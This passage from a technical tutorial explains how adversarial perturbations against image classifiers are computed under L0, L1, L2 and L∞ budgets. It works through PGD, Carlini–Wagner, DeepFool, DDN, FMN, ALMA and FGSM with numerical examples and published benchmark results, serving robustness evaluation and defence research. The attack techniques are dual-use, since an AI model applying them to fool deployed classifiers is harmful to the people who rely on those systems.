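Under L1, the first pixel lowers the score by 0.8 before it reaches its limit. The attacker has to get the remaining 0.4 from the second pixel, which has half the influence, and this adds another 0.2 to the L1 norm. Under L0, the most each pixel can lower the score is its weight multiplied by how far it can move, which gives 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 for the four pixels. None of these reaches 1.2, so the attacker needs two pixels. The L∞ answer stays the same because no pixel has to move by more than 0.15, which is within every pixel's limit.

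The box can also constrain L∞ attacks. If the first pixel started at 0.1, it could contribute only 0.4, so the other three would have to supply 0.8 and the L∞ minimum would rise to 0.2. The box affects sparse attacks sooner because they move a few pixels a long way.

Solving the problem without the box and clipping afterwards can fail. Clipping the L1 solution turns −0.3 into −0.2 and leaves the score at 0.4, so the label does not change. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe how to find the best linear step under both an Lp budget and the box, for any p above 1. Each pixel moves by its usual share or by all the room it has, whichever is less, and a common factor scales the shares so that the step uses the budget. Finding that factor for n pixels takes time proportional to n log n, about as long as sorting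 them.

### From one step to a loop

In a deep network the influence of each pixel changes as the image changes, so an attacker cannot solve the problem in one go. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the linear solution in small steps. It starts from δ = 0 or from a random perturbation within the budget, and each round does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the current image x + δ. The gradient takes the place of the weights.
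2. Add a small step to δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm.
3. If δ is now larger than the budget, project it, which means replacing it by the nearest perturbation within the budget.
4. Clip the image to the box.

"Nearest" here means nearest in ordinary Euclidean distance, whatever norm defines the budget.

| Norm | Direction of the step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
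| L∞ | The sign of the gradient in every pixel | Clip each entry of δ to between −ε and ε |
| L2 | The gradient divided by its length | Rescale δ to length ε |
| L1 | The single pixel with the largest gradient | Soft thresholding |
| L0 | The k pixels with the largest gradients | Keep the k largest entries of δ and set the rest to zero |

Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount t from the magnitude of every entry and sets any entry with magnitude below t to zero. The attacker chooses t so that the remaining magnitudes add up to ε. Rescaling would shrink the entries without making any nonzero entry exactly zero.

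In the four-pixel example (without the box), a plain gradient step of −0.1 times the weights gives (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1). This takes the score from 1.2 to −1.0, but it exceeds all four of the minimum budgets. Projecting it gives:

| Budget | δ after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.15 | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| L2 of 0.256 | (−0.218, 0.109, −0.055, −0.055) | 0 |
| L1 of 0.3 | (−0.25, 0.05, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
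| L0 of 1 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | −0.4 |

For L1, t is 0.15. The L∞ and L1 attacks narrowly fail after one step, but both reach their best solutions after a second identical step and projection. With a plain gradient step, only the L2 perturbation has the right shape immediately. The other two attacks would have needed only one step of size ε if each had stepped in the best direction for its own norm.

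The order of projection and clipping doesn't matter in L∞, because the budget and the box both limit each pixel separately. In L2, clipping after rescaling keeps the perturbation within the budget but can leave some of the budget unused. The problem is worst in L1. In the boxed example, an attack that always steps on the pixel with the largest gradient keeps pushing the first pixel, and clipping keeps returning it to −0.2, so the score stays at 0.4 even with plenty of budget left. An L1 attack has to skip pixels that have no room to move in the step's direction, and it works better with an exact projection onto the budget and the box together.

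The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. In each round, it finds the point in the allowed set that is best under a linear approximation of the objective, then moves δ part of the way towards it. Duhme and colleagues use an adaptive version for norms between L1 and L2, for which projection has no formula as simple as the ones above.

### Why L0 is harder

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The L1, L2 and L∞ budgets define convex sets, but an L0 budget does not. With a budget of one pixel, (−0.3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (−0.15, 0.3, 0, 0), changes two pixels. The Frank–Wolfe method therefore can't be used with an L0 budget, because it relies on moving part of the way between allowed points.

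In practice, a gradient loop can get stuck on the pixels it picked first. Suppose an attack may change only one pixel, the second pixel can rise by at most 0.5, and the first is far from its limits. An attack that starts on the second pixel raises it by 0.5 and reaches a score of 0.2. The next gradient step, −0.1 times the weights, gives the perturbation (−0.4, 0.7, −0.1, −0.1). The attack keeps only the largest entry, the second pixel, and clips it back to 0.5. Every later round repeats this, although lowering the first pixel by 0.3 would have worked.

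An attacker cannot try every combination of pixels, because there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten from the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. With a linear classifier, the attacker can avoid this search by ranking the pixels by weight times the room each has to change, then changing them in that order until the score reaches zero. In a deep network, changing one pixel alters the influence of the others, so the pixels ranked highest at the start may be a poor combination. L0 attacks on deep networks therefore need ways to revise their choice of pixels.

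### How the number of pixels enters

Researchers disagree about whether larger images make classifiers easier to attack, partly because the answer depends on how they measure the perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images of d pixels, each containing one vertical or one horizontal line. They add a small constant a to every pixel in images with a vertical line and subtract it from every pixel in images with a horizontal line. A linear classifier can then label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line.

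An attacker can fool this classifier by removing the constant a from each of the d pixels. The dual-norm formula gives a distance of a in L∞, √d·a in L2 and d·a in L1. With a = 0.01 and 28 × 28 pixels, these distances are 0.01, 0.28 and 7.84. On a larger grid, the L2 and L1 distances grow while the L∞ distance stays the same, even though the classifier still relies on the same small constant.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) scale the Lp budget as d^(1/p), where d is the input dimension, to keep the typical change per pixel fixed. They claim that networks become more vulnerable as images get larger under every Lp norm.

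A small attack raises the loss by about the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. If a typical gradient entry has size g, the dual norm is about d^(1/q)·g. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, multiplying this by the budget gives d·g times the change per pixel for any p. For the increase in loss to stay constant as images grow, g would have to shrink as 1/d. But developers usually start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, which keeps signals from growing or fading between layers. With d inputs, a typical weight has size 1/√d, and so does g. The increase in loss therefore grows as d/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, without allowing for the shrinking weights.

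Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers under several assumptions:

- A ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, follows each hidden neuron and switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights.
- No path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights average zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
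- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- For norms other than L2, every pixel also has to reach the output through the same pattern of connections.

Freshly initialised networks meet these conditions well, but trained ones do not, because training makes the weights depend on each other. The theorem does not cover residual networks, a common design with shortcut connections between layers, even before training.

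The claim about trained networks therefore rests on experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. After training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy on unperturbed images began to fall. The L∞ budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one 8-bit step, so rounding to 8-bit values would erase the perturbations. The experiment is therefore good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about attacks at the larger budgets normally used.

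### Replies to the dimension claim

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) reply in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that input dimension and vulnerability are not inherently linked. They blame batch normalisation, which the CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier experiments used. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using the mean and variance over a batch of examples. The researchers enlarged MNIST digits and trained a small network with and without batch normalisation, and with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives accuracy in per cent under an L∞ attack of size 0.1, in normalised pixel units.

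| Network | 28 pixels per side | 56 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.7 | 53.2 | 47.6 |
| Batch normalisation | 22.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Weight decay | – | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Both | – | 66.2 | 65.1 |

Batch normalisation clearly makes the network less robust at every image size, but robustness still declines as images get larger when it is removed, as the first row shows. Weight decay removes nearly all of that decline, with or without batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues tuned the amount of weight decay separately for each image size, on a linear model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong regularisation removes the effect, so the two groups' results are compatible. Both suggest that vulnerability grows with image size unless developers keep the gradients small.

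Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that replacing every pixel with a b × b block of copies multiplies the L2 distance needed to fool all possible classifiers by exactly b. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the larger images are not inherently easier to attack. Their ordinary MNIST classifiers did become less robust as the digits grew, which they attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the robustness curve became about twice as wide each time the image's side doubled, as the theorem predicts. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost as many entries. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, so the complexity of the images mattered more than their number of entries.

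The same authors prove that some attacks are unavoidable if a class's images spread widely over the space of possible images. If the images are spread evenly and the classifier assigns the class no more than half of the space, more than 99% of them are misclassified or lie within an L2 distance of 1 of an image the classifier labels differently, however many pixels they have. The L∞ version of the bound is nearly useless because it applies only to perturbations of size close to 1, and a perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other.

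Real images are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume each class occupies in three image collections. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and the theoretical bound on the probability became so weak that it fell below zero. This kind of theory therefore does not settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs.

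They also ran the largest of these experiments, with 192 networks. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side instead of enlarging small ones, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. For each network, they found the mean squared error at which an L2 attack fooled it on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell about sixfold between 64 and 400 pixels on food photographs, and more than twentyfold on AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify which generator made each picture.

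Mean squared error is the squared L2 size divided by the number of entries. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side increases that number 39-fold, so the error can fall even as the L2 distance grows. For an adversarially trained residual network, ResNet-50, the L2 distance on food photographs rose about 2.6 times. If the gradient's L2 norm stayed constant, as in the initialisation theory, the distance would stay the same for a given gap between logits. If the images had only gained copied pixels, the best possible distance would rise 6.25 times. The measured rise lies between these two cases. On the generated pictures, the same network's L2 distance fell by about 60%, probably because telling generators apart depends on faint detail that only the larger images keep.

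Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unresolved. One of their four architectures resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, yet the error needed to fool it also fell as images got larger, so a larger network input can't be the explanation for that architecture. The trend isn't always steady, either. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally declined as input size grew, but that very small inputs were also less robust under all but one of the attacks it used.

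An evaluator who compares models with different input sizes should report the change per pixel as well as the L2 or L1 distance, because the two measures can rank the models in opposite orders.

### Where the linear picture fails

The dual-norm formula assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. In a deep network the gradient usually changes, so the formula's estimate can be too small or too large. Suppose that lowering one pixel by t changes the score to 1.2 − 4t + 5t². Using the gradient at t = 0, the formula gives a zero score at t = 0.3, but the actual score never falls below 0.4. If the last term is −5t² instead, the score reaches zero earlier, at about t = 0.23.

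Attackers deal with this by recomputing the gradient at each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear formula repeatedly until the label changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as very effective in practice but notes that it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. The result depends on the steps taken, and different steps may lead to a nearer part of the boundary.

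A guarantee depends on the steepest gradient anywhere near the image, not just at the image itself. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first such guarantees for individual inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended them to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at certain points. They divide the logit gap by the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient within a ball around the image. If the gap is 1.2 and the gradient's L2 norm is 4.69 at the image but reaches 6 elsewhere in the ball, the guaranteed distance is 0.2, compared with the 0.256 calculated from the gradient at the image alone. For large networks, Weng and colleagues estimate the maximum by sampling gradients. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so their score estimates the guaranteed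 distance without proving it.

How much curvature matters depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across networks trained in different ways, and concluded that the linear part of the loss dominates. They tested this at an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The customary 8/255 is about six times larger, and a sparse attack may move a pixel across its whole range. There is less reason to trust a gradient computed at the starting point for changes this large.

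Flat gradients cause a different problem. They give the attack no usable direction even when the boundary is close, which can happen when the attack uses a loss based on probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks by the same factor. Rounding errors can then be larger than the gradient, and at gaps well above 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 is enough to cause this, though it changes neither the labels nor the distance to the boundary. Attacking the logit gap itself avoids the problem, because scaling the logits scales the gap and its gradient by the same factor.

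Some models are built in a way that makes their gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The four-pixel classifier would behave this way if it rounded every pixel to the nearest tenth before scoring it, although moving each pixel by 0.2 in the right direction would still flip the label. Attackers get around this by ignoring the rounding when they compute the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the leading defences of this kind in 2018 with approximate gradients. When PGD fails on a model, an evaluator should therefore check for near-zero gradients before concluding that the boundary is far away.

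## Finding L2 perturbations

A formula gives the smallest L2 perturbation for a linear classifier, but with a deep network an attacker has to search for it. The label can't guide the search because it is either right or wrong and has no gradient. L2 attacks therefore replace the label with a smooth measure of error and balance it against the length of δ. Researchers have found more efficient ways to do this, reducing the number of gradient computations per image from tens of thousands to a few hundred.

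### The penalty method

As Carlini and Wagner describe the earliest L2 attack, Szegedy and colleagues combined the two aims into one sum and minimised it while keeping every pixel in the box:

c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ)

The loss is usually cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label. The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's length is penalised. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if c is too low, the perturbation is much longer than necessary. The right value differs between images, so Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for one value of c after another and kept the closest adversarial example. The attack is known as L-BFGS, after the optimiser they used, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and handles the box constraint directly.

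### DeepFool

DeepFool has no constant to tune. In each round, it applies the linear distance formula to every wrong class and moves straight to the nearest estimated boundary:

δ ← δ − (gap / ‖∇gap‖₂²) · ∇gap

Here the gap is the correct class's logit minus the nearest wrong class's logit. Each round needs the gradient of every logit, so the computation per round grows with the number of classes. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that researchers have largely overlooked this extra computation.

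DeepFool can also overshoot. In the earlier example with a score of 1.2 − 4t − 5t², it moves the image by 0.3 and stops, although about 0.23 would have been enough. The method has no step that shortens a successful perturbation.

### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method but changed the measure of error. Their targeted attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

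Here f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target's logit is the highest. The constant now multiplies the error instead of the length, so a larger c favours success. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Write every pixel of the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1.
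2. For a given c, adjust all the w values with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, for up to 10,000 steps.
3. Lower c if the attack succeeded and raise it if the attack failed, narrowing the range each time (a binary search).
4. Start again from random points near the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. This helps when the optimiser gets stuck.
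5. Round the result to 256 levels and repair it if necessary.

Their L0 attack calls this L2 attack repeatedly, and their L∞ attack replaces the length term with a different penalty.

The four-pixel linear classifier from earlier, with weights (4, −2, 1, 1) and a score of 1.2, shows why the choice of f matters. Ignoring the box constraint, its smallest adversarial perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.256. The table gives the L2 norm of the perturbation that exactly minimises the sum for different values of c.

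| c | f is the logit gap | f is the cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 (label unchanged) | 0.08 (label unchanged) |
| 0.15 | 0.256 | 0.20 (label unchanged) |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.93 |

The logit-gap objective drops to zero at the boundary and doesn't decrease beyond it, so any c above about 0.11 gives the smallest perturbation. With cross-entropy, only c = 0.218 does, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label, and a larger c pushes the image further past the boundary.

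The choice of c matters more for deep networks, even with the logit gap. When c is large, the error term at first outweighs the length term, so the optimiser moves in whichever direction reduces the error fastest, which may lead to a distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations grew longer. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. On 70% of images, the resulting perturbation was at most 5% longer than the shortest found with any c, and on 98% it was at most 30% longer.

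### Seven objectives and three ways to enforce the box

Carlini and Wagner chose their design after testing seven versions of f, each with three ways of enforcing the box, on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each combination, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimiser steps per round. The table gives the mean L2 distance for a randomly chosen target label, with the success rate in brackets.

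| Objective | tanh variable | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
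| Logit gap | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Smoothed logit gap | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 in the second row is not a better result than the 3.47 for the logit gap. That attack failed on more than half of the instances, probably the harder ones. Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three. For the easiest wrong label, for example, distances with clipping inside f ranged from 2.18 to 6.52, and every attack succeeded at both ends of that range.

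They call cross-entropy the worst objective, but their figures don't support this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its perturbations were only 20% to 27% longer than those for the logit gap. The three objectives that use probabilities without a logarithm did much worse.

They explain that no single c suits the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises roughly in proportion to the distance, so its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then climbs steeply. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is far too large by the time the attack reaches the boundary. The average c was a million for the objective that compares the target's probability with 0.5.

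This explanation fits the plain probability objectives better than it fits cross-entropy. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the target's tiny probability, which restores it to a normal size. Cross-entropy's gradient does vanish in an untargeted attack on a confident network. It is unclear which version Carlini and Wagner ran, because the sign in their printed formula would push the image away from the target. In a targeted attack, the main problem with cross-entropy is the overshooting shown in the four-pixel example.

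The choice of box method mattered less for the good objectives. Clipping inside f gave distances about a fifth longer than the other two methods. Once a pixel's variable has moved beyond the limit, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image, so the gradient can't bring it back. Clipping after each step avoids this, but it can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. The tanh variable avoids both problems, although pixels near black or white respond slowly. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.5 by half that amount, but a pixel at 0.01 by only 2% of it. With the logit gap, the tanh variable gave distances of 3.47 and clipping after each step gave 3.41, so the attack's strength doesn't come from tanh.

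### DDN: separating direction from length

The binary search for c makes Carlini and Wagner's attack slow. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger values. Because no fixed c can suit all of these images, their attack, DDN, does not use one.

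DDN keeps a current length ε and uses the gradient only to choose a direction. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to δ.
2. If the current image is already misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε.
4. Clip to the box and, if required, round to 256 levels.

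Scaling the gradient corrects for its changing size. Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1 and set γ to 0.05, so that 100 rounds are enough to shrink ε to the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. They reduce α gradually from 1 to 0.01.

In the four-pixel example, the direction is right from the first round, so DDN only has to find the length. The length reaches 0.263 after 28 rounds, then drops to 0.250, which is too short to change the label. From there it alternates between slightly too long and too short. Each pair of rounds multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations slowly approach 0.256.

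Rony and colleagues compared the untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives mean L2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini and Wagner, fixed c | 1.59 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
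| DeepFool | 1.97 (98) | 0.180 (25) | 0.380 (41) |
| DDN, 100 rounds | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 rounds | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 100 iterations took under ten minutes, while the full Carlini and Wagner search took more than 35 hours. But the Carlini and Wagner search found slightly smaller perturbations on MNIST.

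The table also weakens an earlier claim about DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner reported mean distances of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet for DeepFool, against 0.17 and 0.32 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues used the same network designs but a different implementation of DeepFool, and found 0.180 and 0.380. Carlini and Wagner also attacked many target labels per image and kept the closest result, which takes much more computing than one DeepFool run. Their large lead therefore came partly from the DeepFool code and the extra runs.

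DeepFool is unreliable for other reasons. It fooled the ordinary MNIST classifier on only 75.4% of images. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with an L2 budget of 1.5, robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 69.9% under DDN. Taking the best of the three attacks for each image gave 67.3%, so testing with DeepFool alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by almost 26 points.

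### FMN: an adaptive radius for four norms

DDN rescales every perturbation to length ε, even one that is already shorter. This works in L2 but hinders the search in sparse norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the rescaling with a projection that changes δ only if its norm exceeds ε. The resulting attack, FMN, works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, using the matching projection for each norm.

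FMN uses the logit gap L, which is positive while the label is correct. Each round first updates the radius:

- Before the first success, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / (dual norm of L's gradient).
- After a success, if the current image is misclassified, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ and never exceeds the size of the best perturbation so far.
- If the label has become correct again, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

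The attack then takes a gradient step of L2 length α, projects δ onto the new budget and clips it to the box. Both γ and α shrink over the run, which reduces oscillation around the boundary. In the four-pixel example, the first radius is 1.2/4.69, or 0.256, which is already the right answer. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, instead starts with an unlimited radius to let the attack explore freely at first.

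Each round requires one gradient computation. Pintor and colleagues gave every attack about 1,000 queries, counted as forward passes through the model. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks, the median L2 distances were 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. FMN came within 10% of its final distance after 28 queries and DDN after 13. The differences were larger on an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, where the medians were 1.23, 1.71 and 4.22, in the same order. On another robust MNIST model, DDN did better than FMN, with a median of 0.79 compared with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN.

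These medians are lower than a single run of each attack would typically give, because the researchers ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. This took well over 1,000 queries per image. With one setting for the whole dataset, FMN's median on the MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks rose to 1.42 and DDN's to 2.01. On the undefended MNIST model, DDN did better, with a median of 1.47 against FMN's 1.61. FMN therefore improved L2 attacks only modestly, and its clearest gains were in L1.

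### ALMA: a penalty that adjusts itself

FMN needs a projection for each norm, so it can't use measures of visible difference that have no simple projection. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) had gone back to penalties for this reason in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, ALMA, changes the penalty weight during a single run, so it doesn't have to restart for every value of c.

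ALMA minimises distance + P(d, ρ, μ), where d measures how far the image is from being misclassified. P is a penalty that rises with d. The multiplier μ is its slope at the boundary, and ρ controls how sharply it rises beyond that. A common choice gives P a slope of max(0, μ + ρd). Each round does the following:

1. Compute d and the slope of P at d.
2. Set μ to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times that slope. The weight rises while the label is correct and falls once it is wrong.
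3. Take a gradient step on the whole sum and clip to the box.
4. At regular intervals, multiply ρ by a fixed factor if the attack has found no adversarial example and d has hardly fallen.

Standard augmented Lagrangian methods nearly solve the minimisation before each update of μ, which is too slow for an attack with a few hundred rounds. ALMA updates δ and μ together, using one gradient computation per round. The averaging in step 2 keeps μ from changing abruptly, and on one MNIST image it reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

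ALMA computes d by dividing the logit gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves d unchanged. The same algorithm works for L1, L2 and measures such as LPIPS, and its reported results are competitive with those of attacks designed for each measure.

### How L2 attacks fail

An attack with too large a c can succeed on every image and still find perturbations that are larger than necessary, so a high success rate doesn't show that the distances are good. In the DDN comparison, the fixed-c version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the ImageNet classifier on every image, but its mean distance was twice that of the full search. An evaluator can detect this problem by running the attack for longer or trying more values of c, because the distances will keep falling if the first run stopped too early.

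If c is too small, some attacks fail, and the mean distance can hide those failures. Rony and colleagues used the fixed-c version to reach the hardest wrong label for each MNIST digit. It succeeded on only 31.7% of the digits, with a mean distance of 2.61, while the full search succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 2.54. The two means are close only because the first leaves out the failures. Pintor and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting medians and counting each failed attack as an infinite distance.

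Vanishing gradients are easier to spot, because the perturbation stays at or near zero. Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish by inflating the logits. On one network, Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the mean L1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. L-BFGS and DeepFool then had no gradient to follow, though L-BFGS worked again with the logit-gap objective. For Carlini and Wagner's own attack, distillation raised the mean L2 distance to random targets on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, an increase far too small to justify the robustness claimed for it.

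Rounding is a particular problem for L2 attacks on large images, because a perturbation with a small L2 norm changes each entry very little when it is spread over many entries. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN fooled an ImageNet classifier on 65.8% of images with an L2 budget of 0.15. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that budget changes each entry by about a tenth of an 8-bit step, which rounding would erase. If every changed entry must change by at least one step, the budget allows at most 1,463 changes, or about 1% of the entries.

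Small perturbations can survive rounding if the attack accounts for it during the search. DDN rounded in every iteration and still reached a median L2 norm of 0.32 on 299 × 299 images, where a rounded perturbation of that size can change at most 2.5% of the entries. The published FMN and ALMA update rules clip to the valid pixel range but don't round. Anyone who uses them to make claims about real image files should round the results, check the model's labels again and count as failures any perturbations that no longer work.

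### Solvers in 2026

Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool are now mainly of historical interest for measuring L2 distances. Scionis and colleagues left both out of the pool of attacks they used to build their 2026 ensembles. Their selection procedure repeatedly added the attack that most improved the combined result per query. For L2, it chose ALMA, PDGD (a primal-dual method) and APGDmin, a minimum-norm version of the projected-gradient attack in AutoAttack. In the ensemble with 12,000 total queries, PDGD received about half of them and ALMA a quarter.

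DDN and FMN were in the pool, but the procedure did not pick them for L2 because they added too little to the other attacks to justify their queries. They may still perform well alone. APGDmin uses the same kind of adaptive radius as FMN.

The newer solvers make the largest difference on some ImageNet models. At the usual L2 budget of 3.0, one model's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. The average improvement was 1.5 points across the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had kept out of the selection. All the attacks in their pool need useful gradients, so a model with masked gradients could still look more robust than it is.

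## Finding L∞ perturbations

L∞ attacks are simpler than L2 attacks because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. They can still be difficult because the gradient may change within the allowed range or give no usable direction.

### The fast gradient sign method

The L∞ attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It applies the L∞ solution for a linear classifier to any model, with the gradient g of the loss in place of the weights:

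δ = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation per image. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other allowed perturbation would raise it by more than the FGSM perturbation does.

For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM is exact, because the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more classes, FGSM may not be exact even for a linear model, because usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class. For deep networks it is an approximation, but it caused error rates of 89.4% on MNIST and 87.15% on CIFAR-10. The networks assigned their wrong labels an average probability of about 97%.

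### Why many small steps beat one large step

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance ε. Suppose that changing two pixels by a and b gives the correct class a score of

1 − 4a − b + 20ab

and the budget is 0.2. At the start, raising either pixel lowers the score, so FGSM raises both by 0.2. The score only falls to 0.8, because the last term cancels most of the gain. Once a exceeds 0.05, raising b increases the score. An attack that takes steps of 0.04 and recomputes the gradient each time raises both pixels twice, then starts to lower the second. After six steps the score is −0.04 and the label has changed. After nine, the attack reaches a = 0.2 and b = −0.2, where the score is −0.4.

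*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds similar behaviour in real networks by dividing a line through the input space into the segments on which the network is exactly linear. An image and its FGSM version generally lay on different segments, and the network was much less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption behind taking one large step, which is that the network is roughly linear along it. It doesn't show how much accuracy the step loses, because neighbouring segments can have similar slopes.

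Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that iterated FGSM is projected gradient descent (PGD) with the L∞ step. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, then tested it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

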